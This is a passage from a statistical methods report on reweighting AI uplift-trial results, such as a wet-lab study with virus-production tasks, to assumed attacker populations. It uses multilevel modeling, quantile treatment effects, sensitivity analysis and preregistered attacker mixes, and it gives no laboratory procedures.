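Default priors need care because most software works in log-odds. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 for opinion surveys. Near a 50 percent success rate, a log-odds spread of 1 is roughly 23 percentage points, so this prior would let AI's effect vary a great deal. *Multilevel regression and poststratification*, in the documentation for the statistical software Stan, says that analysts need to set such scales for each problem.

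Kennedy and Gelman recommend a *prior predictive check*, in which the analyst generates imaginary data from the prior alone. For an uplift trial, the analyst would simulate many trials and look at the uplift in each stratum. If AI often raises success from 5 percent to 95 percent in one simulated stratum and leaves another unchanged, the prior is too wide. If uplift never differs between strata by more than a few points, the prior rules out the differences that motivated the reweighting.

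The analyst should fix the main prior before seeing results and publish estimates for a narrow and a wide spread alongside the main ones. Kennedy and Gelman doubt that MRP would help much in an experiment with around 50 people assigned to separate arms, because estimates for new groups would be very noisy or depend strongly on the prior. The constructed trial has 160 people, but only 20 are in the stratum that matters most.

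### When the strata have an order

The basic model assumes no prior knowledge of which strata gain more from AI. Strata A, B and C are ordered by experience, so an analyst who expects uplift to change steadily with experience can pool towards a sloping line instead of a single mean. With a spread of 0.05 around the line, C's estimated uplift is 0.27, and the trained-mix estimate is 0.22 instead of the 0.17 from pooling towards a single mean. The data provide little support for this 5-point change, because the estimated slope is 10 points per level with a standard error of 14.

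A *random-walk prior* assumes only that each level's uplift is probably close to that of the level before it, without requiring a straight line. An autoregressive prior is similar, but the analyst also estimates how strongly neighboring levels resemble each other. Gao and colleagues tested both in simulated opinion polls with 12 age groups, varying the share of older people in the sample from 5 to 82 percent. In samples of 100, the random walk reduced bias by close to 10 percentage points in some groups.

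Unfortunately, the exceptions resemble an uplift trial. The improvement was less reliable in some samples of 100 that had very few people from the oldest groups, which is roughly the situation of stratum C. The researchers found no significant difference between the priors when they used three or six age groups. The constructed trial gives a similar result: random walks with steps of 0.05 and 0.20 give trained-mix estimates of 0.167 and 0.197, compared with 0.168 and 0.202 from the basic model. With three strata, the random walk isn't worth the extra complexity.

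### The model from the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues' post-hoc analysis is the closest thing to MRP in a published uplift trial, but it pools across tasks rather than kinds of people. They fitted four models to the success-or-failure results of all five tasks. Two models included a skill term for each participant, to account for some people tending to do well at everything, and two did not. In each pair, one model estimated AI's effect on each task separately and the other partially pooled the effects across tasks.

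The team chose between the models with *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which scores a model on how well it predicts each result from all the others, with higher scores being better. The participant-level models scored −309.0 with pooling and −310.8 without it. The models without skill terms scored −362.7 and −364.9. Participants clearly differed in skill, but the scores give almost no reason to prefer pooling.

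The chosen model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, higher than the observed 0.79, because it uses all participants' results on each task, and AI users did better at cell culture and virus production. It also pulls the AI effects on different tasks towards each other. The four models gave broadly similar estimates of the pooled effect but differed more on individual tasks, as one would expect when pooling affects the estimates.

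Hong and colleagues also predicted the result for new participants on a new task drawn from the same distribution as the five in the trial. The predicted risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps. Five tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks, so this prediction probably depends on the prior, as the trained-mix estimate does.

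The model predicts results for "new participants" by drawing each one's skill level from the distribution it fitted to the 153 volunteers. Its published description includes no background traits, so a new participant is in effect another adult from the Boston area with little laboratory experience. An interval for new participants accounts for uncertainty about who else might have volunteered, but not for the difference between volunteers and attackers.

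Predicting for attackers would require three additions:

- **Covariates.** The model needs traits such as bench skill that explain part of the difference between participants. Otherwise it has no way to represent an attacker who is more skilled than the volunteers for a known reason.
- **Interactions with AI access.** The effect of AI has to vary with those traits. A skill term that raises success in both arms leaves AI's odds ratio unchanged.
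- **A target table.** The analyst needs the attackers' share of every combination of traits.

The first addition can matter even without the second. Suppose AI doubles everyone's odds of success. Someone with a 5 percent chance unaided would then have a 9.5 percent chance, a risk ratio of 1.9 and an uplift of 4.5 points. Someone with a 60 percent chance unaided would have a 75 percent chance, a risk ratio of only 1.25 but an uplift of 15 points. A risk ratio averaged over the volunteers therefore doesn't apply to a more skilled group, even if the odds ratio is the same for both.

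Kennedy and Gelman discuss how to build the target table when no real population distribution exists, as with the situations in which a psychological effect occurs. They suggest defining an artificial distribution that represents what the researcher wants to generalize to. An assumed attacker mix is such a distribution. MRP can average over it as easily as over a census, but this doesn't make the mix more accurate.

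### Checking the model

An analyst can check the model by simulating trials with known true uplifts and measuring how far the estimates miss. When the spread is fixed, as in the simple model, the analyst can calculate the typical error without simulation. The next table shows the typical total error for the trained mix, in percentage points, as the true uplift in C varies. The true uplifts in A and B stay at 0.10 and 0.15, and the standard errors stay at their values in the constructed trial.

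| True uplift in C | Pooling, spread 0.05 | Pooling, spread 0.20 | Direct weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| 0.30 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.50 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 12.6 |

Pooling beats direct weighting unless people in C gain much more than the others, and pooling with a prior spread of 0.20 does slightly better even then. This is a fairly strong argument for some pooling with a wide prior. The narrow prior does worst when C's uplift is 0.50, which is when a developer would most need to know about that uplift. Its average estimate is then 0.20, while the true value is 0.355.

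Cross-validation is a weaker check. In *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people and tested whether cross-validation scores ranked models by how well they estimated the population average. The scores identified the best and worst models but got the order of the others wrong. Errors in predicting individuals can cancel in the average, so a model that predicts individuals slightly better may not estimate the population average better. The best model also differed between small groups. Reweighting the scores to match the population didn't solve the problem.

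These scores leave out one person at a time, so most of that person's stratum is still in the data. A more relevant test would leave out a whole stratum and predict it from the rest. In the constructed trial, A and B alone predict an uplift of 0.14 for C with a spread of 0.05, and the observed value is 0.30. The difference is well within chance, but any observed uplift in C from −0.31 to 0.59 would have passed, so this test could hardly have failed. Kuh and colleagues warn that when pooling is too strong and a group is small, the model won't correct the pooling. Leaving out strata becomes useful when a trial has many of them, or when several trials cover different kinds of people.

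### How MRP hides an empty stratum

When a stratum has no volunteers, direct weighting has no result to multiply, so the gap is visible. MRP automatically produces an estimate by assuming that the stratum's AI effect comes from the same bell curve as the others, and the final average doesn't show that the stratum had no data.

For example, no volunteer resembled group D, the experienced quarter of attackers. With a spread of 0.05, the simple model gives them an uplift of 0.165 with a standard error of 0.098. The pooled standard error for stratum C, which has 20 volunteers, is 0.093, so the estimate for a group with no data appears almost as precise as the estimate for a group with data. The estimate for all attackers is 0.168 with a standard error of 0.081, which to three decimal places is the same as for the trained mix without group D.

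The small standard error comes from the assumption that strata differ little. Raising the spread to 0.20 increases the standard error to 0.25 for group D and 0.16 for group C, so a wider prior shows more of the uncertainty. No prior of this kind allows for experienced people belonging to a different distribution. The prediction also depends on the form of the model. With a spread of 0.05, pooling towards the sloping line gives group D an uplift of 0.36, more than twice the 0.165 from pooling towards one mean.

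Kennedy and Gelman state that MRP isn't designed for groups with nobody in the sample, and that these cases need strong assumptions or wider data collection. The same problem arose in the real school trial on which Gao and colleagues based their simulation. The trial sampled about 70 of some 12,000 schools, and its analysts calculated separate effects only for the schools they had observed.

An analyst of uplift can follow that example by reporting the covered attackers separately and treating any figure for the rest as a scenario, as with other ways of handling an empty profile. The published table should list the number of volunteers in each arm next to every modeled uplift. Without those counts, an uplift of 0.165 with a standard error of 0.098 can look informative even when neither arm had any volunteers with that profile.

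## Carrying over the whole distribution of scores

The calculations so far have used a task that people either pass or fail. The average then describes each arm completely, because if 55 percent passed, 45 percent failed. Many trials record a score instead, and two groups with the same average score can contain very different numbers of highly capable people.

Suppose everyone scores 40 out of 100 without AI, and an attacker needs 80 for a usable result. One AI model adds 10 points to every score, so nobody reaches 80. Another adds 50 points for a fifth of people and nothing for the rest, so that fifth reaches 90. The average uplift is 10 points in both cases, but only the second model enables anyone to carry out the attack.

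Averages have hidden large differences across the distribution in real experiments. *What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006) analyzed a trial that randomly assigned about 4,800 women in Connecticut to either the existing welfare rules or new rules that let them keep more of their earnings. Over the first seven quarters, the new rules raised average earnings by $82 a quarter, which was not statistically significant. But earnings hardly changed in the lower half of the distribution, rose between the 49th and 82nd percentiles, and fell between the 88th and 97th. The changes ranged from a loss of about $300 to a gain of about $500, although the evidence for the losses was weak.

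Calculating averages within strata may not solve the problem. In a later working paper on the same trial, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2014) simulated earnings as if the program had affected everyone in a subgroup equally. The simulated distribution matched the real one poorly. An analyst who reweights average uplifts in strata A, B and C could similarly miss a few people in C who gain a great deal.

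### Weighted quantiles

A quantile is the score at a given rank, such as the median or the 90th percentile. A *quantile treatment effect* is the difference between the two arms at the same rank. Sun, Moodie and Nešlehová (2021), in *Causal Inference for Quantile Treatment Effects*, give a weighted version for a chosen target population. Their example is river pollution, where high concentrations matter more than the average. For an uplift trial, the method has three steps:

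1. In each arm, calculate the weighted share of people who score at or below each value *y*:

   *F*(*y*) = (sum of *w* for people scoring *y* or less) ÷ (sum of *w* for everyone in the arm)

2. Invert this cumulative distribution. The quantile *Q*(*q*) is the smallest score *y* for which *F*(*y*) is at least *q*.

3. Subtract at the same rank:

   effect at *q* = *Q*(*q*) with AI − *Q*(*q*) without AI

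The analyst uses the same weights as for an average. Economists and medical researchers already carry over whole distributions this way. *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions* (2009) combines one group's outcomes at each profile with another group's mix of profiles, for example to study the gender wage gap. *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes* (2022) reweights a trial's survival curves, which show the share of patients still alive at each time, to a target population. Using the method for a modeled population of attackers is this report's proposal.

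An analyst has to combine the groups' score distributions before finding the quantiles. Suppose that 60 percent of attackers are beginners, who all score 20 without AI and 30 with it, and 40 percent are experienced people, who all score 60 without AI and 90 with it. The median for all attackers rises from 20 to 30, an effect of 10. Averaging the two groups' median effects would give 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 30 = 18, which is the average uplift but not the effect at the median.

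The two weighted distributions should also describe the same mix of people. Nguyen and colleagues recommend balancing the arms against each other first, if necessary, and then weighting the sample as a whole. They advise against matching each arm to the target separately, because this can upset the balance on traits that nobody recorded in the target population. But simulations by Josey and colleagues favored separate matching. With either method, analysts can check whether the arms are still balanced on traits that only the trial recorded.

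### Five people in each arm

The next example is separate from the constructed trial. Each arm has five people, listed from the lowest score to the highest, and people in the same row have the same weight.

| Weight | Score without AI | Score with AI | Share at or below, unweighted | Share at or below, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 45 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 60% | 40% |
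| 1 | 50 | 75 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 80 | 85 | 100% | 100% |

Without weights, the cumulative share first reaches 50 percent in the third row, so the medians are 40 and 50. With weights, it first reaches 50 percent in the fourth row, so the medians rise to 50 and 75. Weighting also moves the 80th percentile from the fourth row to the fifth.

| | Unweighted effect | Weighted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13 | 11.5 |
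| Median | 50 − 40 = 10 | 75 − 50 = 25 |
| 80th percentile | 75 − 50 = 25 | 85 − 80 = 5 |

Weighting barely changes the average effect. But it moves the largest gains from near the top of the distribution to the middle, which could matter a lot to a developer worried about the most capable attackers.

The weighted effect of 5 at the 80th percentile depends on one person in each arm, because the top scorer in each arm has 40 percent of that arm's weight. Without the top scorer in the internet arm, the effect would be 85 − 50 = 35. Without the top scorer in the AI arm, it would be 75 − 80 = −5.

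Large weights make estimates of upper quantiles unreliable in bigger trials too. In an unweighted arm of 80 people, the 90th percentile is the ninth-highest score. If the top scorers all had the weight of 4.8 that the trained mix gives people with bench experience, the 90th percentile would be the second-highest score. Even in the much larger Connecticut trial, Bitler and colleagues left the 98th and 99th percentiles out of their graphs because the estimates varied too much. For a trial of about 160 people, it seems more realistic to estimate the median and perhaps the 75th percentile than the 90th.

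Analysts also need to state how they define a quantile. Many programs interpolate between neighboring scores, and one common interpolation rule would give an unweighted effect of 21 at the 80th percentile instead of 25. The difference shrinks when there are more participants near that rank.

The same weighted distributions give the share of people at or above a fixed score. In the example, AI raises the weighted share of people with scores of 75 or higher from 40 to 60 percent.

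### The extra assumption

Estimating quantiles requires the stronger assumption that, in each arm, volunteers and attackers with the same profile have the same distribution of scores. Degtiar and Rose note that for an average uplift, it is enough for the two groups to have the same average gain.

For example, suppose volunteers with a certain profile all gain 10 points from AI. Attackers with that profile also gain 10 points on average, but the lower-scoring half gain nothing and the higher-scoring half gain 20. The average uplift carries over correctly, but the effect at the 90th percentile is 10 points for the volunteers and 20 for the attackers.

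The stronger assumption also changes which traits belong in the weights. If steady hands raise scores equally in both arms of the trial, they don't affect the average uplift, but they can affect quantiles by changing who scores near the top. In the earlier group of 60 percent beginners and 40 percent experienced people, the effect at the 80th percentile is 90 − 60 = 30. Now suppose all the beginners have steady hands, which add 50 points to their scores in both arms, so they score 70 without AI and 80 with it. The average uplift is still 18, but the effect at the 80th percentile falls to 90 − 70 = 20.

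An analyst who wants quantiles should therefore adjust for traits that strongly predict scores, as well as traits that change the uplift.

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that the stronger assumption can fail even when researchers have dealt well with selection into the trial and assignment to the arms, and it derives bounds on the average effect for that case. Attackers who face a harder task or are more determined than paid volunteers could easily have a different spread of scores, even if their average gain were similar.

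### Quantile effects and individual gains

An effect of 10 at the median is the difference between the scores of two different people, one in each arm, and the trial doesn't show how either would have scored in the other arm. The effect equals the gain of a person in the middle only under *rank invariance*, which means that AI leaves everyone's position in the ranking unchanged.

Suppose the two columns of scores in the example came from the same five people, with and without AI. AI could keep their ranking or reverse it.

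| Score without AI | Score with AI, ranking kept | Gain | Score with AI, ranking reversed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 85 | 65 |
| 30 | 45 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 45 | −5 |
| 80 | 85 | 5 | 30 | −50 |

Both cases give the same scores in each arm, so the average effect and every quantile effect are the same. In the first case everyone gains, while in the second the strongest person loses 50 points. Quantile effects tend to understate how much individual gains vary. According to a general result in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022), the average squared quantile effect is never larger than the average squared individual effect. Here the average squared individual effect is 215 with the ranking kept and 1,775 with it reversed.

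Rank invariance seems unlikely for AI assistance. A model may help weaker people catch up, or mislead people who trust it too much. Luck also changes the ranking, since the same person could do well in the laboratory one week and badly the next. *Heterogeneous Earnings Effects of the Job Corps by Gender Earnings* (2019) mentions a weaker condition, rank similarity, which allows random changes in rank. It would allow for changes due to luck, but not for a model that systematically helps weaker people overtake stronger ones.

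Much of what matters for misuse doesn't require either condition. The weighted quantiles show how capable a population of attackers would be with and without AI. If the 90th percentile rises from 60 to 80, the best tenth of attackers would score at least 80 instead of at least 60, whether or not they are the same people. Bitler and colleagues add that a positive effect at any quantile means the treatment helps some people, and a negative effect means it harms some.

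Trial results can also set bounds on individual gains. In the five-person example, AI could have lowered the scores of as many as three people, from 80 to 75, 50 to 45 and 40 to 30. The other two would then have gained 85 points between them. At least two of the five must have gained, however the scores are paired. Du and Li (2026) similarly note in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* that a treatment can help on average but harm most people.

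Their method calculates limits for the whole distribution of individual effects and allows for the uncertainty of random assignment. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) gives an earlier method for testing, for example, whether the tenth-largest individual gain exceeds 20 points. Neither method needs rank invariance, but both describe only the people in the experiment, so an analyst would have to extend them before making claims about an attacker mix.

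### How far participants got in the Active Site trial

A participant's progress through a task, like a score, gives more detail than pass or fail. Hong and colleagues divided four of their five laboratory tasks into five to seven successive steps each, from starting the task to completing it, and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. This suited their data because many participants failed early, sometimes before they had worked out which materials to request, and a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish them from participants who almost finished.

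The AI arm had a higher share of participants at every one of the 22 steps except the last step of DNA assembly. The 21 results in its favor are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones, and participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying to produce the virus.

The team then fitted a separate *proportional-odds* model to each task. It assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting at least as far as a given step by the same factor, *r*, at every step:

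odds of reaching step *k* or beyond with AI = *r* × the same odds without AI

The posterior probability that *r* is above 1, meaning that AI helps people progress, ranged from 81 to 96 percent across the tasks. This is stronger evidence that AI helps than the result for the core sequence, but it is still moderate, since a probability of 81 percent leaves nearly a one in five chance that AI didn't help.

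A single factor for all steps can also hide a different effect on completing the task. The published rates for cell culture imply an odds ratio of about 1.7 for reaching the task's intermediate milestone and 1.8 for completing it, which fits the model well. For DNA assembly, the odds ratio is about 1.3 at the milestone but 0.8 at completion. The difference could be due to chance, since only 26 people completed the task. But if AI mainly helps people start, the model could show a benefit even though no more people finish. Participants with AI submitted their first request for DNA assembly materials sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the others.

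Reweighting these steps to an attacker mix would be simple. The analyst weights each participant, finds the weighted share of each arm that got at least as far as each step, and subtracts one arm's share from the other's. This doesn't require the proportional-odds assumption. Unlike an average step number, it also doesn't treat the steps as equally far apart.

Suppose the constructed trial had recorded a halfway step. In stratum A, 4 of 10 people reach it without AI and 6 of 10 with it. In B, the numbers are 36 and 45 of 60, and in C they are 9 of 10 in both arms. Weighting the uplifts by each mix gives:

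| Outcome | Volunteers | Novice mix | Trained mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the halfway step | 0.138 | 0.165 | 0.065 |
| Completed the task | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.235 |

Under the novice mix, AI helps slightly more with reaching the halfway step than with finishing. Under the trained mix, it mostly helps people finish, because nearly everyone with bench experience gets halfway without it. A developer concerned mainly about trained attackers might therefore concentrate safeguards on the later steps.

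If there are many traits, the analyst could instead add them to the proportional-odds model, let AI's effect vary with them, and average the predicted steps over the attacker mix. This would make better use of small strata but bring back the assumption that AI's odds ratio is the same at every step. For a harmful task, the analyst should compare the model's predictions with the weighted shares at the last step, where the assumption matters most and the fewest participants remain.

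## Testing the result against other attacker mixes

Nobody can check the attacker shares that go into a reweighted estimate, so an analyst should find out how much the answer depends on them. For post-stratification this takes only simple arithmetic. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the attackers' shares of strata A, B and C, the estimated uplift in the constructed trial is:

0.10 × *a* + 0.15 × *b* + 0.30 × *c*

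Every mix therefore gives an estimate between 0.10 and 0.30. Moving 10 percent of attackers from A to C adds 2 percentage points to the uplift, moving them from B to C adds 1.5, and moving them from A to B adds only 0.5. An analyst with limited time to study attackers should spend it on estimating the share with bench experience.

### A table of named mixes

The easiest test is to calculate the uplift under several plausible mixes. One is equal thirds, which is what the novice mix became in the earlier example among people who attempt an attack.

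| Mix | Shares of A, B and C | Uplift | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice mix | 60, 30 and 10% | 0.135 | −0.10 to 0.37 |
| Everyone in B | 0, 100 and 0% | 0.150 | −0.03 to 0.33 |
| The volunteers' own mix | 12.5, 75 and 12.5% | 0.163 | 0.01 to 0.31 |
| Equal thirds | 33, 33 and 33% | 0.183 | −0.01 to 0.38 |
| Trained mix | 10, 30 and 60% | 0.235 | −0.01 to 0.48 |

The table shows two kinds of uncertainty. Changing the mix moves the estimate by 10 points from the top row to the bottom. Sampling error makes each interval at least about 30 points wide, even if the mix in that row is exactly right.

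An analyst who is unwilling to name exact shares can set limits on them instead. If 40 to 70 percent of attackers belong to C and the rest are split in any way between A and B, the uplift ranges from 0.18 (40 percent in C, the rest in A) to 0.255 (70 percent in C, the rest in B). Zhang's taxonomy similarly allows a range of tiers when the analyst is unsure about an actor or is describing a varied population.

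### Whether the mix matters at all

The trained mix gives an uplift 0.10 higher than the novice mix. Both mixes have 30 percent in B, so the difference comes entirely from moving half of the attackers from A to C:

0.50 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10

The difference in uplift between the two mixes has a standard error of 0.50 × √(0.037 + 0.041), or 0.14, where 0.037 and 0.041 are the variances of the uplifts in A and C. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.37. The trial therefore can't show that the mix matters, or which mix gains more from AI.

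The mix may still matter, because the interval also includes a difference of 0.30, which would be very large. If the trained mix truly gained 20 points more than the novice mix, a trial like this one would find a statistically significant difference only about 30 percent of the time. Detecting a true difference of 10 points 80 percent of the time would take about 2,400 people, recruited in the same proportions.

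Showing that the mix makes little difference is harder still, because the whole interval has to fit inside a narrow margin. For a margin of 5 points either way, the trial would need about 4,800 people even if the estimated difference were zero.

A narrow prior in a multilevel model pulls the estimates for the two mixes together, so close agreement between them isn't evidence either.

### The share at which the decision changes

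A table of mixes doesn't show exactly where a conclusion changes. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if uplift exceeds 0.20, a level invented for this example. Keep A and B in the ratio of 1 to 3, as in the trained mix. Their average uplift is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1375, so the uplift for all attackers is:

0.1375 × (1 − *c*) + 0.30 × *c*

This equals 0.20 when *c* is 0.0625 ÷ 0.1625, or about 38 percent. That share, the *tipping point*, depends on the ratio of A to B, falling to 33 percent if nobody is in A and rising to 50 percent if nobody is in B. The estimate is therefore below 0.20 whenever less than a third of attackers have bench experience, and above 0.20 whenever more than half do. Between those shares, the decision also depends on the split between A and B.

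Specialists who disagree on the exact share may still agree that it is well below a third. If they do, the developer doesn't need a better estimate of the mix. If their estimates fall on both sides of the tipping point, more research on attackers could change the decision.

Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, solves the same problem for a policy that helps one group and harms another. The average effect is zero when the benefiting group's share of the population equals the size of the harm divided by the difference between the two effects. If AI added 10 points for one group of attackers and subtracted 5 for another, the average would be negative whenever the first group made up less than a third of attackers.

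The tipping point is also an estimate, and in a small trial one participant's result can change it a lot. If one of the eight people in C who succeeded with AI had failed, the uplift in C would have been 0.20, and the overall estimate would have reached 0.20 only if every attacker belonged to C. If one more had succeeded, the tipping point would have been 24 percent. At the calculated tipping point of 38 percent, the interval for the uplift runs from 0.02 to 0.38.

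### A probability distribution over mixes

Trying one mix after another gives a range of results but doesn't show which are more likely. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes this as the main drawback of ordinary sensitivity analysis in epidemiology. The usual remedy is to assign a probability distribution to the unknowns and simulate.

The simplest distribution for shares that must add up to 1 is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive number for each stratum. Each number divided by the total is that stratum's average share, and a larger total means more confidence that the shares are close to those averages. With 1, 3 and 6 for strata A, B and C, the average shares are those of the trained mix, and the share in C has a 95 percent chance of lying between 30 and 86 percent. With 10, 30 and 60, the averages are the same, but the share in C would rarely differ from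 60 percent by more than 10 points. With 1, 1 and 1, every possible mix is equally likely.

Statisticians have methods for deriving these numbers from an expert's judgments. Zapata-Vázquez, O'Hagan and Bastos (2014), in *Eliciting expert judgements about a set of proportions*, start from the Dirichlet distribution as the usual choice. Oakley (2021), in *Eliciting a Dirichlet Distribution*, works through their example of a doctor judging what proportions of severely infected children given a new antibiotic would survive in good condition, survive with lasting effects or die.

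The analyst can then combine uncertainty about the mix with sampling error:

1. Draw a mix from the Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw an uplift for each stratum from a bell curve centered on its estimate, with its standard error as the spread.
3. Average the drawn uplifts, using the drawn shares as weights.
4. Repeat thousands of times and sort the results.

*Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* follows a similar procedure for errors in studies of pesticides. It uses the median result as the estimate and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of an interval. The next table gives the standard deviations, in percentage points, that such a simulation would produce for the constructed trial.

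| Belief about the mix | Average uplift | Spread from the mix | Spread from sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the trained mix | 23.5 | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Dirichlet with 1, 3 and 6 | 23.5 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| Dirichlet with 1, 1 and 1 | 18.3 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 12.7 |
| Even chance of the novice or trained mix | 18.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 13.3 |

In every row, sampling error in the stratum uplifts contributes much more uncertainty than the attacker mix does, even for an analyst who considers every mix equally likely. The two sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the smaller one adds little. The choice of distribution over mixes still affects the decision because it changes the average uplift. The chance that uplift exceeds 0.20 is about 60 percent in the first two rows and about 45 percent in the others.

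*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* recommends this kind of analysis mainly for very large studies, where sampling error is a small part of the total uncertainty. In a 160-person trial, sampling error is most of it. If the results stayed the same and every mix were equally likely, the trial would need about 1,300 participants for sampling error to be as small as the uncertainty from the mix. For smaller trials, the simulation is mostly useful for showing that adding participants would reduce the uncertainty more than better information on attackers would.

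The Dirichlet distribution can also misrepresent what an analyst believes. A single total sets the confidence in all the shares, so an analyst who is sure about A's share but unsure how the rest divides between B and C can't express that. The distribution also can't represent the last row of the table, where the analyst expects one of two very different mixes and nothing in between.

A more basic problem is that the mixes may describe different populations, rather than being rival guesses about one. Degtiar and Rose note that different target populations have different average effects. If the novice mix describes everyone who intends an attack and the trained mix describes the people who get far with one, both uplift figures can be right, and their average applies to neither group. A probability distribution over mixes makes sense only after the analyst has chosen one group of attackers and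 is unsure about its makeup.

### The worst case

A cautious developer may prefer to know the highest uplift possible under any reasonable mix of attackers. The maximum over all mixes is 0.30, when every attacker has bench experience. A more useful worst case limits how unusual the mix can be.

One way is to limit the size of the group. In *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), the analyst looks for the worst average effect in any subgroup that makes up at least a given fraction of the study's participants. For misuse, "worst" means the highest uplift. The analyst ranks people by the estimated uplift of their stratum and averages from the top down until the group is large enough. For half of the constructed trial's volunteers, that means everyone in C (12.5 percent of the sample) and half of the sample from B:

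(0.125 × 0.30 + 0.375 × 0.15) ÷ 0.50 = 0.1875

The worst-case estimated uplift is 0.30 for a group containing an eighth of the volunteers and 0.225 for one containing a quarter. It falls to the decision level of 0.20 at 37.5 percent of the volunteers, so no larger group defined by these strata has an estimated uplift above that level.

The largest weight in a mix limits the fraction of the volunteers that can have that mix. In the trained mix, the largest weight is 4.8, for people in C, so the mix can occur only in subgroups of up to 1 ÷ 4.8, or about 21 percent, of the volunteers. An analyst who tests only subgroups containing at least half of the volunteers has therefore not tested the trained mix.

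Jeong and Namkoong show why this test is worthwhile. In 2009 survey data on nearly 83,000 people in the United States, enrolling in Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, was associated with more visits to doctors. The average effect was clearly significant, but the worst-case effect was not, even for subgroups as large as 80 percent of the sample. In later years, as the population changed, the average effect lost significance too. In a survey experiment, by contrast, asking about spending on "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" changed people's answers so consistently that the worst-case effect remained significant for subgroups as small as 20 percent.

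The survey experiment had more than 20,000 participants. Jeong and Namkoong show that smaller subgroups require larger samples, and expect unstable estimates when the subgroup is very small. In a small trial, searching for a worst case also tends to select the stratum whose estimate chance has raised the most. If AI added 16 points in all three strata of the constructed trial, the largest of the three estimates would average roughly 30 points, about the same as the observed uplift in C.

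The other way is to start from a central mix and limit how far the other mixes can be from it, for example by capping the share of attackers who change strata. With equal thirds as the central mix, the uplift ranges from 0.163 to 0.203 if up to 10 percent of attackers change strata, and from 0.143 to 0.223 if up to 20 percent do.

Spini turns this around and asks for the smallest change in the mix that would overturn a claim. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

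sum over strata of new share × log(new share ÷ original share)

The estimated uplift exceeds 0.20 under the trained mix. The nearest mix where it no longer exceeds 0.20 has 18.2 percent of attackers in A, 42.4 percent in B and 39.4 percent in C, at a distance of 0.09 from the trained mix. Spini proposes reporting this distance as a "third number" next to the estimate and its standard error.

A distance of 0.09 is hard to interpret without other distances to compare it with. For a health insurance experiment in Oregon, Spini compares the equivalent distance with how much the populations of other American states differ from the participants. No comparable records exist for attackers, but an analyst can use the named mixes instead. The equal-thirds mix is 0.24 from the trained mix and the novice mix is 0.90 from it, so the claim fails at a much smaller change than a switch to either one.

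Spini also links the distance to the number of people an observer would need to see to notice the change. A standard chi-squared test would need about 50 randomly chosen attackers to have an 80 percent chance of telling the trained mix from the one that overturns the claim. START's list includes 148 perpetrators whose education is on record, but they are not a random sample, which is a bigger obstacle than their number.

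Both methods consider only the kinds of people who took part in the trial. Spini excludes mixes with people unlike any participant, because the uplift for those people could be anything. As *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) points out, a uniform sample can therefore look more robust than a varied one just because it covers fewer populations. If the constructed trial had admitted nobody from C, every mix of the remaining groups would have given an uplift between 0.10 and 0.15. The claim that uplift is below 0.20 would then have passed every test in this section, even though the trial would have provided no information about attackers with bench experience.

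### Choosing the mix to get the answer

One objection to reweighting is that analysts can choose the mix that gives the result they want. In the constructed trial, someone who wants an uplift below 0.20 only has to assume that fewer than a third of attackers have bench experience, and no record of attackers is good enough to prove that assumption wrong.

Registering the attacker mix before the team learns which results came from which arm prevents the analyst from choosing a mix to fit those results. Zhang proposes a public registry, modeled on the American Economic Association's trial registry, that would timestamp developers' attacker profiles before the evaluation results are known. An independent body would check that a developer's safety policy describes its attackers fully and that each evaluation matches that description. The registry would leave out details that could help an attacker.

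Zhang's registry would record profiles, but not the share of attackers with each profile. To reweight, the analyst would also have to register those shares, the definitions of the strata and the decision level. Without registered strata, the analyst could change the uplift by merging strata after seeing the results. Merging B and C, for example, lowers the uplift for the registered trained mix from 0.235 to 0.164.

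Registration doesn't stop a developer from choosing a favorable mix in advance. If earlier trials suggest that trained people gain the most, a developer that wants a low figure can register a mix of novices. Letting outsiders set the mix is a better protection, especially if the developer doesn't choose them. But outsiders may also prefer a high or low figure, and the best informed may work for governments and be unable to explain their reasons. It seems best to ask several outsiders separately and publish the uplift under each person's mix instead of pressing them to agree.

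Publishing the full range over all mixes, 0.10 to 0.30 here, means that nobody can manipulate the result by choosing the shares. But the range often includes the decision level, as it does here, and so doesn't settle the decision. The range also depends on how the strata are defined. Merging B and C narrows it to between 0.10 and 0.17, and no mix then reaches 0.20. Splitting the strata more finely usually widens it, partly because small groups have noisier results.

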